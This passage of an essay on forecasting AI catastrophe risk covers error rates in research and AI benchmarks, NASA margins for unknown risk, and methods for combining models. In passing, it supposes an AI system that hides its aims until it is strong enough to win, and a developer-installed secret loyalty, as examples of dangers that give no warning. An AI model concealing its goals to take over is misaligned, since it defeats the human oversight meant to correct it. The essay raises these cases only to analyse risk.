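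| | 28% | reanalyses in which a significant estimate lost its significance or changed direction |
| Social and behavioural sciences, 2009–2018 | 26% | reanalyses that reached an inconclusive or opposite answer |
| | 51% | papers whose finding didn't replicate on new data |
| AI, 2018–2025 | 99.2% | papers in which GPT-5 flagged at least one mistake |
| | 27% | papers in which it flagged a potentially substantive mistake |

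The 25% figure for coding errors is probably too low, because many authors don't share their raw data or the code that cleans it. Brodeur and colleagues also found that more experienced teams reported fewer robust results. The articles they examined came from journals that require authors to share data and code, so articles elsewhere may have more errors.

The AI checker raised false alarms and missed real mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of its flags themselves and confirmed 263. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes they had planted in their own papers. Adjusting its average of 4.66 flags per paper for both problems gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, if planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. More than half of the flags concerned formulas or proofs.

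"Substantive" is also a loose standard. One paper reported that a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Both the checker and a human reviewer called this error substantive because it could mislead readers, but a misreported size does not necessarily change any result.

The replication rate depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55%, compared with 49% of papers. The rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success. A finding can also fail to replicate by chance, or because it holds only for the people in the original study.

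### Any error, a changed result, a wrong conclusion

A claim such as "half of all papers contain errors" can easily pass for a claim that half of all papers are wrong. Three rates need to be kept apart: the share of papers with any error, the share with an error that changes a result, and the share whose main conclusion is wrong. The psychology data provide an example. In 1,000 typical articles:

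1. About 496 have at least one p-value that doesn't match.
2. About 129 have a mismatch large enough to change whether a result is statistically significant.
3. About 14 have a mismatch of that size in their main result. This assumes that each article's conclusion depends on one p-value, which is as likely to be wrong as any other. Across all the articles, 1.4% of p-values had such a mismatch.

In the earlier chain estimate, the risk is 5% if the argument holds and 20% if it fails. Using these three rates as P(not-A), the probability that the argument fails, gives a total risk of 12.4%, 6.9% or 5.2%. Only the last rate is based on the same definition of failure as the 20% figure.

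The 14 articles cover only one kind of mistake. Brodeur and colleagues came closer to counting wrong conclusions directly. Of roughly 80 studies that had originally reported significant results, three (just under 4%) had no significant results left after reanalysis. But the teams doing the reanalyses mostly used the original data, so they couldn't discover whether those data were misleading.

A paper without any errors can still reach a wrong main conclusion. Its sample may have been misleading by chance, or it may have relied on a theory that later turned out to be false. That is why the replication failure rate can be 51% when only 12.9% of psychology articles have a mismatch that changes a result. Lord Kelvin could have done every calculation perfectly and still been wrong about the age of the Earth. For a forecast about AI, this kind of failure is probably a bigger danger than an error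 in the working.

### Errors in AI benchmarks

Forecasts of AI capabilities often rely on benchmarks, which are sets of problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The later figure may include less serious errors as well as newly found ones.

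SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix problems in real software. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of its 500 problems before OpenAI included it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the problems in a later audit had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI audited only the 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, and hard problems are more likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, but the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

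OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of human reviewers identified 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about another audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

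Errors in a benchmark can bias scores in either direction. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions, weak tests accept incomplete ones, and a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 percentage points of the latest score, so at least 10 points must come from broken tasks.

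A forecast that relies on a benchmark with errors in 42% of its problems does not necessarily have a 42% chance of being wrong. Models may keep the same ranking after the errors are corrected, and progress may still look fast. The errors matter most when a forecast depends on when AI will reach a particular level, as Carlsmith's first premise did with its deadline of 2070. They matter less for stage 1 of the five-stage estimate, which has no deadline, and hardly at all for stage 2, which is about what training does to a system's aims.

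### Choosing a class for an AI forecast

No one can count how many forecasts of AI catastrophe have reached the wrong conclusion, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and may never happen. None of the classes above closely matches these forecasts, so they are more useful for judging an argument's calculation, model and theory separately.

Errors in doses, spreadsheets and p-values are evidence of how often people miscalculate. Such errors hardly matter for the five-stage estimate, but they could matter a great deal for a computer simulation with thousands of lines of code.

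The SCORE reanalyses are the closest comparison for the model. Analysts who had the same question and data as the original researchers, but chose their own methods, did not reach the same conclusion 26% of the time. Using five stages is also one of several reasonable choices, and it probably has less support than the typical choice of statistical method because there is little data to test it against.

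Replication on new data is the nearest comparison for the theory, because Stage 2 assumes that what works on current AI systems will also work on far more capable ones. About half of the findings in SCORE failed on new data, even though the new studies were usually much closer to the originals than future AI systems may be to present ones. But SCORE tested only positive findings, and journals tend to favour striking results, which are more likely to be partly due to luck. A theory that nobody selected for a striking result might do better.

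As with Kelvin's omission, multiplying the rates for models and theories would count some failures twice, because a poor analysis can also make a study fail to replicate.

On this evidence, a reasonable starting range for P(not-A) in an estimate like the blogger's is 25% to 50%. The lower end treats the argument as about as likely to fail as a typical statistical analysis, and the upper end as about as likely to fail as a typical finding. Both comparisons are loose, and someone with good reasons could go outside the range. But a figure like 1% would need special justification, because it would make the forecast more reliable than articles in leading economics journals, even when those articles are tested only by reanalysing the same data.

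This range may be precise enough for a decision. With a chain estimate of 5% and a 20% risk if the argument fails, the total is between 8.75% and 12.5%. Someone who would act differently if the total were above 8% doesn't need to choose a point within the range, because any P(not-A) above 20% puts the total above 8%.

Readers can also judge the particular argument. In SCORE, people predicted whether findings would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy. If about half of findings fail to replicate, and people are equally accurate about those that replicate and those that don't, a finding they expect to replicate has roughly a 23% chance of failing, and one they expect to fail has roughly a 77% chance. None of the three automated methods in SCORE predicted replication consistently well. We don't know whether people are as good at judging arguments about AI, since they get no feedback on them.

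### Checking and incentives

Incentives can push errors in one direction. Significant results are easier to publish, and Brodeur and colleagues found unusually many published results just past the threshold for significance. In the reanalyses that bunching disappeared, and the share of significant results fell from 53% to 43%. With AI risk, a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate, while a campaigner may benefit from a high one. If an estimate agrees with what its author wanted to find, the forecaster should raise P(not-A), and should also expect that if the argument has failed, the true risk differs from the estimate in the direction the author would not have wanted.

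Forecasters also get less feedback on their errors. A hospital can notice when a patient receives the wrong dose, and a programmer can see a program crash, but a forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance may never learn whether that was a good estimate. But public forecasts do attract motivated critics. Kent found mistakes in the collider safety reports that their authors had missed, and Harms's reply to the blogger led the two to agree on more precise stages. A forecast that has survived such criticism deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to refute.

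### Adjusting for length, review and replication

A longer argument has more places where an error can occur. If each of n steps has an independent chance p of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ord and colleagues' rate of one in 1,000 gives about 3% for 30 steps, and a rate of one in 100 gives 26%. The blogger's calculation is short, but his figures rest on longer arguments. If those arguments depend on ten independent claims, each with a 3% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is badly wrong is 26%.

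The formula usually gives too high a figure, because errors tend to cluster. The psychology articles had an average of about 15 p-values each, and 9.7% of all p-values didn't match. If errors were independent, nearly 80% of the articles would have had at least one mismatch, but only about half did. Some articles report many more p-values than others, and some authors are probably more careless.

How much review lowers P(not-A) depends on how many flaws the reviewers can find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms.

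Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and a reviewer who would find 71% of such flaws reports none. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that there is a flaw falls to

0.3 × 0.29 / (0.3 × 0.29 + 0.7) = 11%

If the likely flaws are missing considerations, the reviewer might find only 10% of them. A clean report would then lower the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%. The main doubts about a catastrophe estimate often concern what it leaves out, so forecasters should ask reviewers what is missing as well as what is wrong. Proof-checking software has a similar limit. It can verify that every step of a mathematical argument follows from its premises, but it can't verify that those premises describe future AI systems.

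Replication helps only if it redoes the part in doubt. Brodeur and colleagues' teams could reproduce the published results of 85% of the articles with the original data and code, yet about a quarter of the articles contained coding errors. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty result. When teams rewrote the analysis in different software, 3 of 23 attempts produced major differences. Multiplying the blogger's five numbers again is like rerunning the code. A better test is to have someone who hasn't seen his stages or reasons answer the same question by building an estimate from scratch.

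Agreement between two forecasters is weaker evidence that the first forecaster's argument is sound if they would be likely to agree even when it is flawed. Suppose the second forecaster would reach a similar answer 80% of the time if the argument is sound and 40% of the time if it is flawed. Agreement then reduces the probability that the argument is flawed, P(not-A), from 30% to 18%. If the second forecaster has read the same books and shares the first's theory, the 40% might be 70%, and agreement would reduce P(not-A) only to 27%.

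## Setting aside probability for causes nobody has listed

No matter how long people search, they will probably miss some routes to a catastrophe. A forecaster can allow for these with a reserve, which is probability set aside for causes nobody has named. Choosing its size by intuition is risky because people adjust too little for what a list leaves out. The forecaster can instead base the size on how far earlier risk estimates fell short once accidents had revealed what was missing.

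Engineers have such a record for rockets and nuclear reactors. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways an accident could happen, judge the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, contrast this with estimates of the risk of dying on the road, which use statistics that count every death, whatever caused it. Someone with little driving experience who tried to list every kind of fatal crash would leave out a lot. A new spacecraft has no such statistics, so its engineers have to rely on a list.

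### How far past estimates fell short

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares each system's known risk with its total risk. Known risk comes from the accident scenarios that engineers listed and understood. Total risk also includes the causes they missed or underestimated.

For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues started from a detailed model that NASA built after losing Columbia in 2003. Other analysts had already used it to estimate the risk of losing the crew at each earlier launch, given the design at the time, and put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. The team then estimated the known risk, which is what a detailed analysis would have found before the two fatal accidents. For the causes of those accidents, a booster failure and debris hitting the craft during ascent, they used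 the values that analysts assigned after the later improvements. Just before flight 25, when Challenger was lost, the total risk was about 5 times the known risk. Before flight 87 it was about 3 times.

Nobody did that detailed analysis in the early 1980s. A 1982 estimate based on engineering judgment put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, at least 80 times lower than the later figure for the first flight. A 1983 estimate that relied more on data gave about 1 in 35. The factor of 5 therefore describes how much risk a good analysis would have left out, and the shortfall can be far larger when the analysis is poor.

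The Shuttle accidents came from dangers that engineers knew about but underestimated. One was that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and the other was that foam from the fuel tank could damage the craft. A reserve based on the Shuttle therefore covers both unlisted causes and listed causes whose probabilities were set too low. A forecaster who corrects the listed probabilities separately and then adds the full reserve will count some errors twice.

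Benjamin and colleagues had no risk assessments for most of the early rockets, so they inferred the ratios from launch failures. New rockets tend to fail often, and engineers fix each cause as it appears. Across the 19 launch systems they examined, 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. They assumed that failures fell steeply at first because engineers were removing unknown causes. They estimated the known risk at the first launch by extrapolating backward from the slower decline that came later.

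For the Soviet Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, the fitted curves start at a 72% chance of failure from all causes and 7.3% from known causes, a ratio of about 10. The ratio was about 3 for the American Atlas and about 1 for Delta. Delta's was low because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches and so exposed most of the hidden faults before Delta flew.

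These ratios are weaker evidence than the Shuttle's because they compare a rocket's early record with its later one, and nobody knows which early failures an analyst would have listed. Engineers may have understood some of the causes and launched anyway.

In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a core melt at one per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima counted as one event. That is about one per 5,000 years, or 4 times the predicted rate. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is 10 times the predicted rate.

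If the predicted rate had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But three accidents are a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate runs from about 0.8 to 12. In addition, the study analysed American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

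### From ratios to margins

Benjamin and colleagues reviewed the literature on accidents to find out why some systems have more hidden risk than others. Some causes are in the design, such as parts that interact in complicated ways, new technology, and designs scaled up beyond engineers' experience. Others are in the organisation, where managers may put cost ahead of safety, discourage staff from speaking up, or fail to oversee contractors. Time pressure also matters, and one method for predicting human error multiplies the error rate by five when people are constantly short of time.

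They used this to recommend margins for new systems. The table simplifies their categories and adds the last two columns, which follow from the second.

| Conditions | Unknown risk as a multiple of known risk | Total as a multiple of known risk | Share of total that is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 | 100% |
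| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 2 | 50% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and open management | about 2 | 3 | 33% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and hierarchical management | about 4 | 5 | 20% |
| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management | up to 9 | up to 10 | 10% or more |

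If a programme in the fourth row will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, its listed risks may add up to no more than 1 in 500.

The margin is a multiple of the known risk, rather than a fixed amount, because fixing a known problem often prevents unknown ones. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. But a narrow fix may lower only the known risk, in which case the multiple should be larger.

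The zero in the first row is optimistic. Youngblood and Dezfuli call the idea that a risk assessment describes the mature system "a hope, rather than an insight", because every modification can introduce new faults. Late in the Shuttle programme, for example, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More debris then hit the craft, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective analysis.

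NASA still tells its managers to allow for hidden risk, but it leaves the size of the allowance to the analyst instead of prescribing a single multiplier. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, warn that estimates based only on identified scenarios are systematically too low. They advise analysts to look for warning signs that accompanied past losses, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure, and to base the size of the margin on those. In one illustrative example, a known 1% chance of losing the crew becomes 5% in total. The programme in that example fits the third row of the table, where a multiple of 3 would give a total of 3%. Another illustration, about cost overruns, adds only 50% to the known risk.

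A multiplier also magnifies any inconsistency in the number it multiplies. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) that NASA had no consistent way of calculating the chance of losing a crew, so the result could depend on who calculated it. NASA has since moved away from detailed rules on risk assessment, announcing in January 2023 that it had cancelled its procedural requirements for the method. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, instead ask programmes to argue, with evidence, that their risk is within agreed limits.

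### The completeness factor

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, calculate the unknown risk from two other numbers. One is the known risk from the analysis, and the other is what experts believe the total risk to be, given their experience of similar systems. If known and unknown causes are independent,

unknown = (total − known) / (1 − known)

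If the known risk is 10% and experts believe the total is 30%, the unknown risk is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. This is more than the 20-point difference between the total and the known risk because both kinds of failure would happen together in about 2% of cases. If the experts' total is lower than the known risk, the formula gives a negative number. Either the analysis is too pessimistic or the experts are too optimistic, and someone has to work out which before going on.

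The completeness factor is the share of the total risk that an analysis has identified. Here the analysis found a risk of 10% and the experts put the total at 30%, so the factor is 10/30, or a third. Everett and Dezfuli use the factor to revise the experts' opinion after the analysis. In their illustration, they assume that an analysis typically finds about 30% of the total risk. A finding of 10% then implies a total of about 33%, and the experts adjust their estimate of 30% in light of this.

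Dividing the known risk by the completeness factor gives the total risk, but calculating the completeness factor requires already knowing the total, so some of the information has to come from elsewhere. For rockets, it comes from launch history. Failure rates have bottomed out at around 1 in 200, so Everett and Dezfuli think it reasonable to doubt that a new design will do better than 1 in 500, whatever its engineers calculate.

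They don't think the need for an outside figure is much of a restriction, because they believe someone with no opinion about the total risk has no grounds to suspect missing causes. That claim is too strong, because if reviewers keep finding new routes to a disaster, a forecaster has good reason to think the list is incomplete, even with no idea of the total risk.

For AI catastrophe, the outside figure would have to be another judgment. If the blogger's direct answer to the whole question were 10%, the formula would combine it with his chain estimate of 2.6% to give an unknown risk of 7.6%, which would only measure the gap between his two judgments.

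### Estimating what is missing from what is rare

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require an assumption about the total number of kinds. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Under this estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events so far.

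Suppose a database contains 40 AI incidents, and six kinds of incident appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15%. This is because if one of the 40 incidents were removed at random, there would be a 6/40 chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so new to someone who had seen only the other 39.

The estimate depends on how the analyst sorts the incidents. Merging two of the one-off kinds into a single kind leaves four one-off kinds and lowers the estimate to 10%. Splitting a kind that occurred twice into two separate kinds gives eight and raises it to 20%. Several incidents may also have a single origin, such as one faulty model, in which case the 40 incidents provide less information than 40 independent ones would.

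Even if the 15% estimate were exact, it would be the share of *incidents* that are of a new kind. It can be used as the share of catastrophe risk to set aside for unlisted causes only if catastrophes come from the same mix of causes as incidents. In that case, a list of every kind seen so far would cover 85% of the risk, and a listed risk of 2.6% would mean a total of about 3%.

This is doubtful for AI, because some dangers might give no minor warnings. Youngblood and Dezfuli divide accidents into those whose cause had already produced milder problems and those whose cause destroyed the system the first time it appeared. Challenger and Columbia belong to the first group, since similar anomalies had occurred on earlier flights. An AI system that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win would belong to the second. A slow loss of human influence might never produce anything people would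 record as an incident.

Developers also fix the problems they notice and replace their models with more capable ones, so the next 40 incidents will involve different systems from the last 40. The Good–Turing estimate, however, assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, as further pages of a book usually do.

### Why a catch-all is hard to update

A reserve should change when new evidence arrives, whatever its initial size. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. The philosopher Abner Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, discussed what he called the catch-all hypothesis, that none of the theories anyone has seriously proposed is true. This hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it predicted the evidence.

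Suppose a catastrophe is on its way, with a 70% chance that it will come by a listed route and a 30% chance that it won't. A year then passes without warning signs. The listed routes would produce such a quiet year half the time. If q is the chance of a quiet year on an unlisted route, the new probability of an unlisted route is

0.3 × q / (0.3 × q + 0.7 × 0.5)

If q is 50%, the answer stays at 30%. If q is 90%, because the unlisted dangers are hard to see coming, it rises to 44%. If q is 10%, it falls to 8%. The forecaster can't work out q from the unlisted routes, because nobody knows what they are.

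The forecaster can still compare the listed routes with one another. If a quiet year is twice as likely under one route as under another, observing one doubles the odds of the first route relative to the second, whatever the probability of the catch-all. Some evidence also bears on the catch-all indirectly. If five outside experts look for missing routes and find none, the list is probably more complete than it seemed, though this is evidence about the list and the people who checked it.

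When somebody thinks of a new route, a simple rule is to take its probability out of the catch-all and keep the proportions among the older routes the same. If AI takeover had 40% of the risk, misuse 20% and the catch-all 40%, giving a new route 10% would reduce the catch-all to 30%, and takeover would still be twice as likely as misuse.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that the old proportions shouldn't always survive when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, because it may change how they ought to see the old ones. Suppose a forecaster realises for the first time that a developer could give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person. Behaviour that had looked like the system pursuing its own goals might instead be the result of hidden orders. Some of the evidence for takeover then becomes evidence for misuse, and the ratio of two to one has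 to change.

Under the rule, each discovery also shrinks the catch-all by using up part of a fixed total, even though a discovery can be a sign that more are coming. A forecaster who expected reviewers to find one new route but sees them find five might reasonably give the catch-all more probability than before, even after moving those five routes out of it.

### Applying the factor to the AI estimate

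If the blogger's five stages captured 30% of the risk, the total would be 2.59% (his result before rounding) divided by 0.3, or 8.6%. The formula for unknown risk then gives a reserve of 6.2%. NASA's margins for new systems would instead put the total between 5.2% and 26%. Someone might argue for the upper half of that range because AI development has several of the features that raise the margin, including new technology, competition between developers, and systems scaled up beyond anyone's experience.

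But the comparison with rockets is weak. Benjamin and colleagues say that their margins apply only when the known risk agrees with results from similar systems that have a long operating record and a full risk assessment. The blogger's figures are judgments about events that have never happened. There is also little systematic work on AI to borrow from. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that current methods often make no serious attempt to assess the set of pathways to harm.

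A rocket engineer lists ways to fail, so a missing item means that the risk is higher than the estimate, whereas the blogger lists safeguards, so adding a forgotten one would lower his estimate. His 30% chance that ordinary training fails may also already cover failures he couldn't have named, in which case setting aside extra probability for unlisted causes would count them twice.

A completeness factor applies only to one particular list of causes. The blogger's 8% for deliberate misuse exceeds the 6.2% reserve and brings his total to 10.4%, so by his own figures 8.6% is too low as an estimate of all risk from AI. Dividing 10.4% by 0.3 to get 35% would also be wrong, because the longer list has fewer gaps and needs a higher factor. Dividing any estimate above 30% by 0.3 gives a probability greater than one.

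It is better to add the named routes first and then choose a reserve for what remains. Nobody can justify a precise figure for the reserve, but a range may be enough, as with the chance of argument failure, if every reasonable assumption supports the same decision. Youngblood and Dezfuli suggest the same check for new spacecraft. If a forecaster thinks that the blogger's stages and misuse together cover between 50% and 90% of the total risk, the total is between 11.5% and 21%. Someone who would act differently above 8% needs no further precision, because the whole range is above that threshold. Someone whose threshold is 15% has to decide whether the two named routes cover more or less than about 70% of the risk, and might do better to look for a third route instead.

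## Combining several models of the same risk

A forecaster who adds a reserve for what a model omits is still relying on one model. Another way to handle structural uncertainty is to build several models of the same risk, each with different assumptions, and combine their estimates. Statisticians have developed methods for this, mostly for problems with far more data than catastrophes provide.

### Bayesian model averaging

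Statisticians often pick the model that fits best and then calculate as though it were certainly right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that this leads to overconfident conclusions and to decisions that are riskier than they seem. The method in their title keeps all the candidates:

1. Give each model a prior weight, which is the probability that it is the true one. The weights add up to 100%.
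2. When data arrive, multiply each weight by the probability that the model had given to those data. Then divide by the total, so that the weights add up to 100% again.
3. Average the models' predictions using the new weights.

For a catastrophe X, data D and a list of models M₁, M₂ and so on, the formulas are

P(X given D) = the sum, over all the models, of P(X given Mₖ and D) × P(Mₖ given D)

P(Mₖ given D) = P(D given Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / (the sum of the same product over all the models)

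Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument is the same kind of average with only two entries, "sound" and "unsound".

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, 3% and 20% under three models with prior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.05% + 0.9% + 4%, or 4.95%. Then a serious warning incident happens, which had a chance of 10%, 30% and 60% under the same models. Multiplying each prior weight by the model's chance of the incident gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, and dividing these by their sum gives new weights of 19%, 35% and 46%. If the incident leaves each model's own estimate of the catastrophe unchanged, the average rises to 10.3%.

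*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) applied the method to the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper took six models of how the chance of seal erosion depends on the conditions, including models based on three standard S-shaped curves (logit, probit and complementary log-log). He gave the models equal prior weights, then updated the weights using data from the earlier flights.

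| What the chance of erosion depends on | Weight after the data | Chance of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (complementary log-log) | 28.2% | 97% |
| Temperature (logit) | 28.6% | 90% |
| Temperature (probit) | 30.0% | 85% |
| Temperature and leak-test pressure (logit) | 6.4% | 88% |
| Temperature and its square (logit) | 6.3% | 54% |
| Neither temperature nor pressure | 0.5% | 5% |
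| Weighted average | | 88% |

The data cut the weight of the last model, which some people involved in the launch decision had favoured, from one in six to one in 200. The other five models fit the earlier flights almost equally well but give different estimates at 31°F, where nobody had any data. An earlier analysis had used only the logit model with temperature, and its estimate was also 88%. Its 90% range was 50% to 100%, while Draper's was 33% to 100%. Averaging barely changed the estimate, but it showed that the earlier range was too narrow.

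The weights can also depend on a choice that hardly affects a model's predictions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model with one unknown quantity, which the data place between −1 and 1. Before seeing the data, the analyst must estimate how widely the quantity might range. Typical ranges of 10 and 1,000 lead to nearly the same predictions once the data are in. But the wider range divides the model's weight by roughly 100, because it spreads the model's probability over many values that turn out to be wrong.

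### When none of the models is true

Each weight is the probability that a given model is the true one, and the weights add up to 100%, so the method assumes that one of the listed models is true. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) says it is nearly impossible in practice to list the true process. If the true process isn't on the list, the method puts more and more weight on the wrong model closest to it as data accumulate.

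Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The model centred on 3 is only slightly closer to the truth than the one centred on 4. But 50 observations averaging 3.4 favour the model centred on 3 by about 148 to 1, and 200 observations with the same average favour it by hundreds of millions to one. Someone reading those weights would think the centre was certainly 3.

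Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each gives to the one left out. After doing this for every observation, the analyst looks for the weights that make the following as large as possible:

the average, over all observations, of log(w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first model gave to the observation not used to fit it, and w₁ is that model's weight. The weights are no longer the probabilities that the models are true. In the example with eight models, stacking mixes several of them instead of selecting one, and it predicts better except when there are very few observations.

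Stacking also handles duplicate models better than Bayesian averaging. When Yao and colleagues added extra copies of the model centred on 4, Bayesian averaging gave that curve more and more weight and its predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected apart from small numerical differences. The same problem can arise when a forecaster weights every published model of a risk equally. The average of 0.1%, 3% and 20% is 7.7%. If two more groups publish slight variations on the 20% model, the average rises to 12.6%, though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. Statisticians can correct for this by giving similar models smaller prior weights, but this requires judging how similar the models are.

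Stacking can only mix the models it has, and *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out that this can't reproduce a true distribution that isn't a mixture of those models. For example, a 60/40 mix of the curves centred on 3 and 4 has the right average, 3.4, but is too wide. Stacking also needs a lot of data. Yao and colleagues found its estimates of predictive accuracy poor when there were fewer than five observations for each quantity the model had to estimate, and a catastrophe that has never happened provides none.

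### Two ways to average the same three numbers

Without data, the forecaster has to choose the weights and also a rule for combining the estimates. The 4.95% above is a linear average. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The forecaster converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), raises the odds to the power of the weight, multiplies the results, and converts back to a probability. For the three models,

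0.001001^0.5 × 0.03093^0.3 × 0.25^0.2 = 0.00845

which is a probability of 0.84%, about a sixth of the linear average. The table shows how the two rules respond when one of the models changes.

| Estimates from the three models | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 3%, 20% | 4.95% | 0.84% |
| 0.1%, 3%, 40% | 8.95% | 1.0% |
| one in a million, 3%, 20% | 4.90% | 0.027% |
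| 0, 3%, 20% | 4.90% | 0 |

The linear average depends mostly on the highest estimate, which accounts for four fifths of the 4.95%, while the geometric mean depends mostly on the lowest and is zero if any estimate is zero.

The linear average is right when exactly one of the models is true and each model's weight is the probability that it is true. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a model in which the risk is 20%, that model alone contributes 4 percentage points, however low the other models' estimates are. A combined estimate below 4% would therefore contradict the forecaster's own weights.

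The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which several people estimate the same probability and each has already allowed for being wrong. Their answers are then like imprecise measurements of one quantity, and using it assumes that they are about as likely to be too high as too low by a given factor. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, the combined odds triple too, whereas the result of a linear average with fixed weights depends on whether people update before or after combining their estimates.

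The geometric mean is dangerous for catastrophe estimates when the inputs come straight from models. A model's estimate of one in a million is usually conditional on the model being right. In the third row of the table, such an estimate lowers the combined risk about thirtyfold, although the forecaster gives that model only a 50% chance of being true. This repeats the mistake Ord and colleagues warned about. A reasonable compromise is to use the geometric mean to combine several people's judgments about the same model, and the linear average to combine models that can't all be true.

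### How well combinations have worked

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University asked 43 economists and energy experts to forecast oil prices. They used ten leading economic models and twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Draper reports that in the main scenario, the ten models' predictions for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The experts concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, rather than whether they would. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

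The range reflected only the differences among the ten models in one scenario. Draper redid the forecast, weighting all twelve scenarios and allowing for error in each prediction, and got a 90% range of $20 to $92. Only about 40% of the variance (a standard measure of spread) came from differences between models within a scenario. Another 40% came from differences between scenarios, and 20% from prediction error.

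Draper thinks that decision makers with this forecast would have hedged more, and that $13 was "by no means out of the question". But the combined forecast's first percentile was $14, so it gave less than a 1% chance to a price as low as the actual one. He also had to choose the size of the prediction error himself, after the price was known. No choice of weights on the scenarios could have brought the average down to $13, because the lowest scenario averaged $29. An average always lies between its highest and lowest inputs, so it can't correct a mistake that they all make in the same direction.

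Combining models often helps in less dramatic cases, though sometimes only slightly. Hoeting and colleagues found that averaging models improved predictions on new data in their examples. In one example, 81% of the liver disease patients whom the averaged model classed as high risk died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that each pick a single model. Draper, in a published comment, called this "hardly a rousing victory", since each percentage is uncertain by 5 or 6 points.

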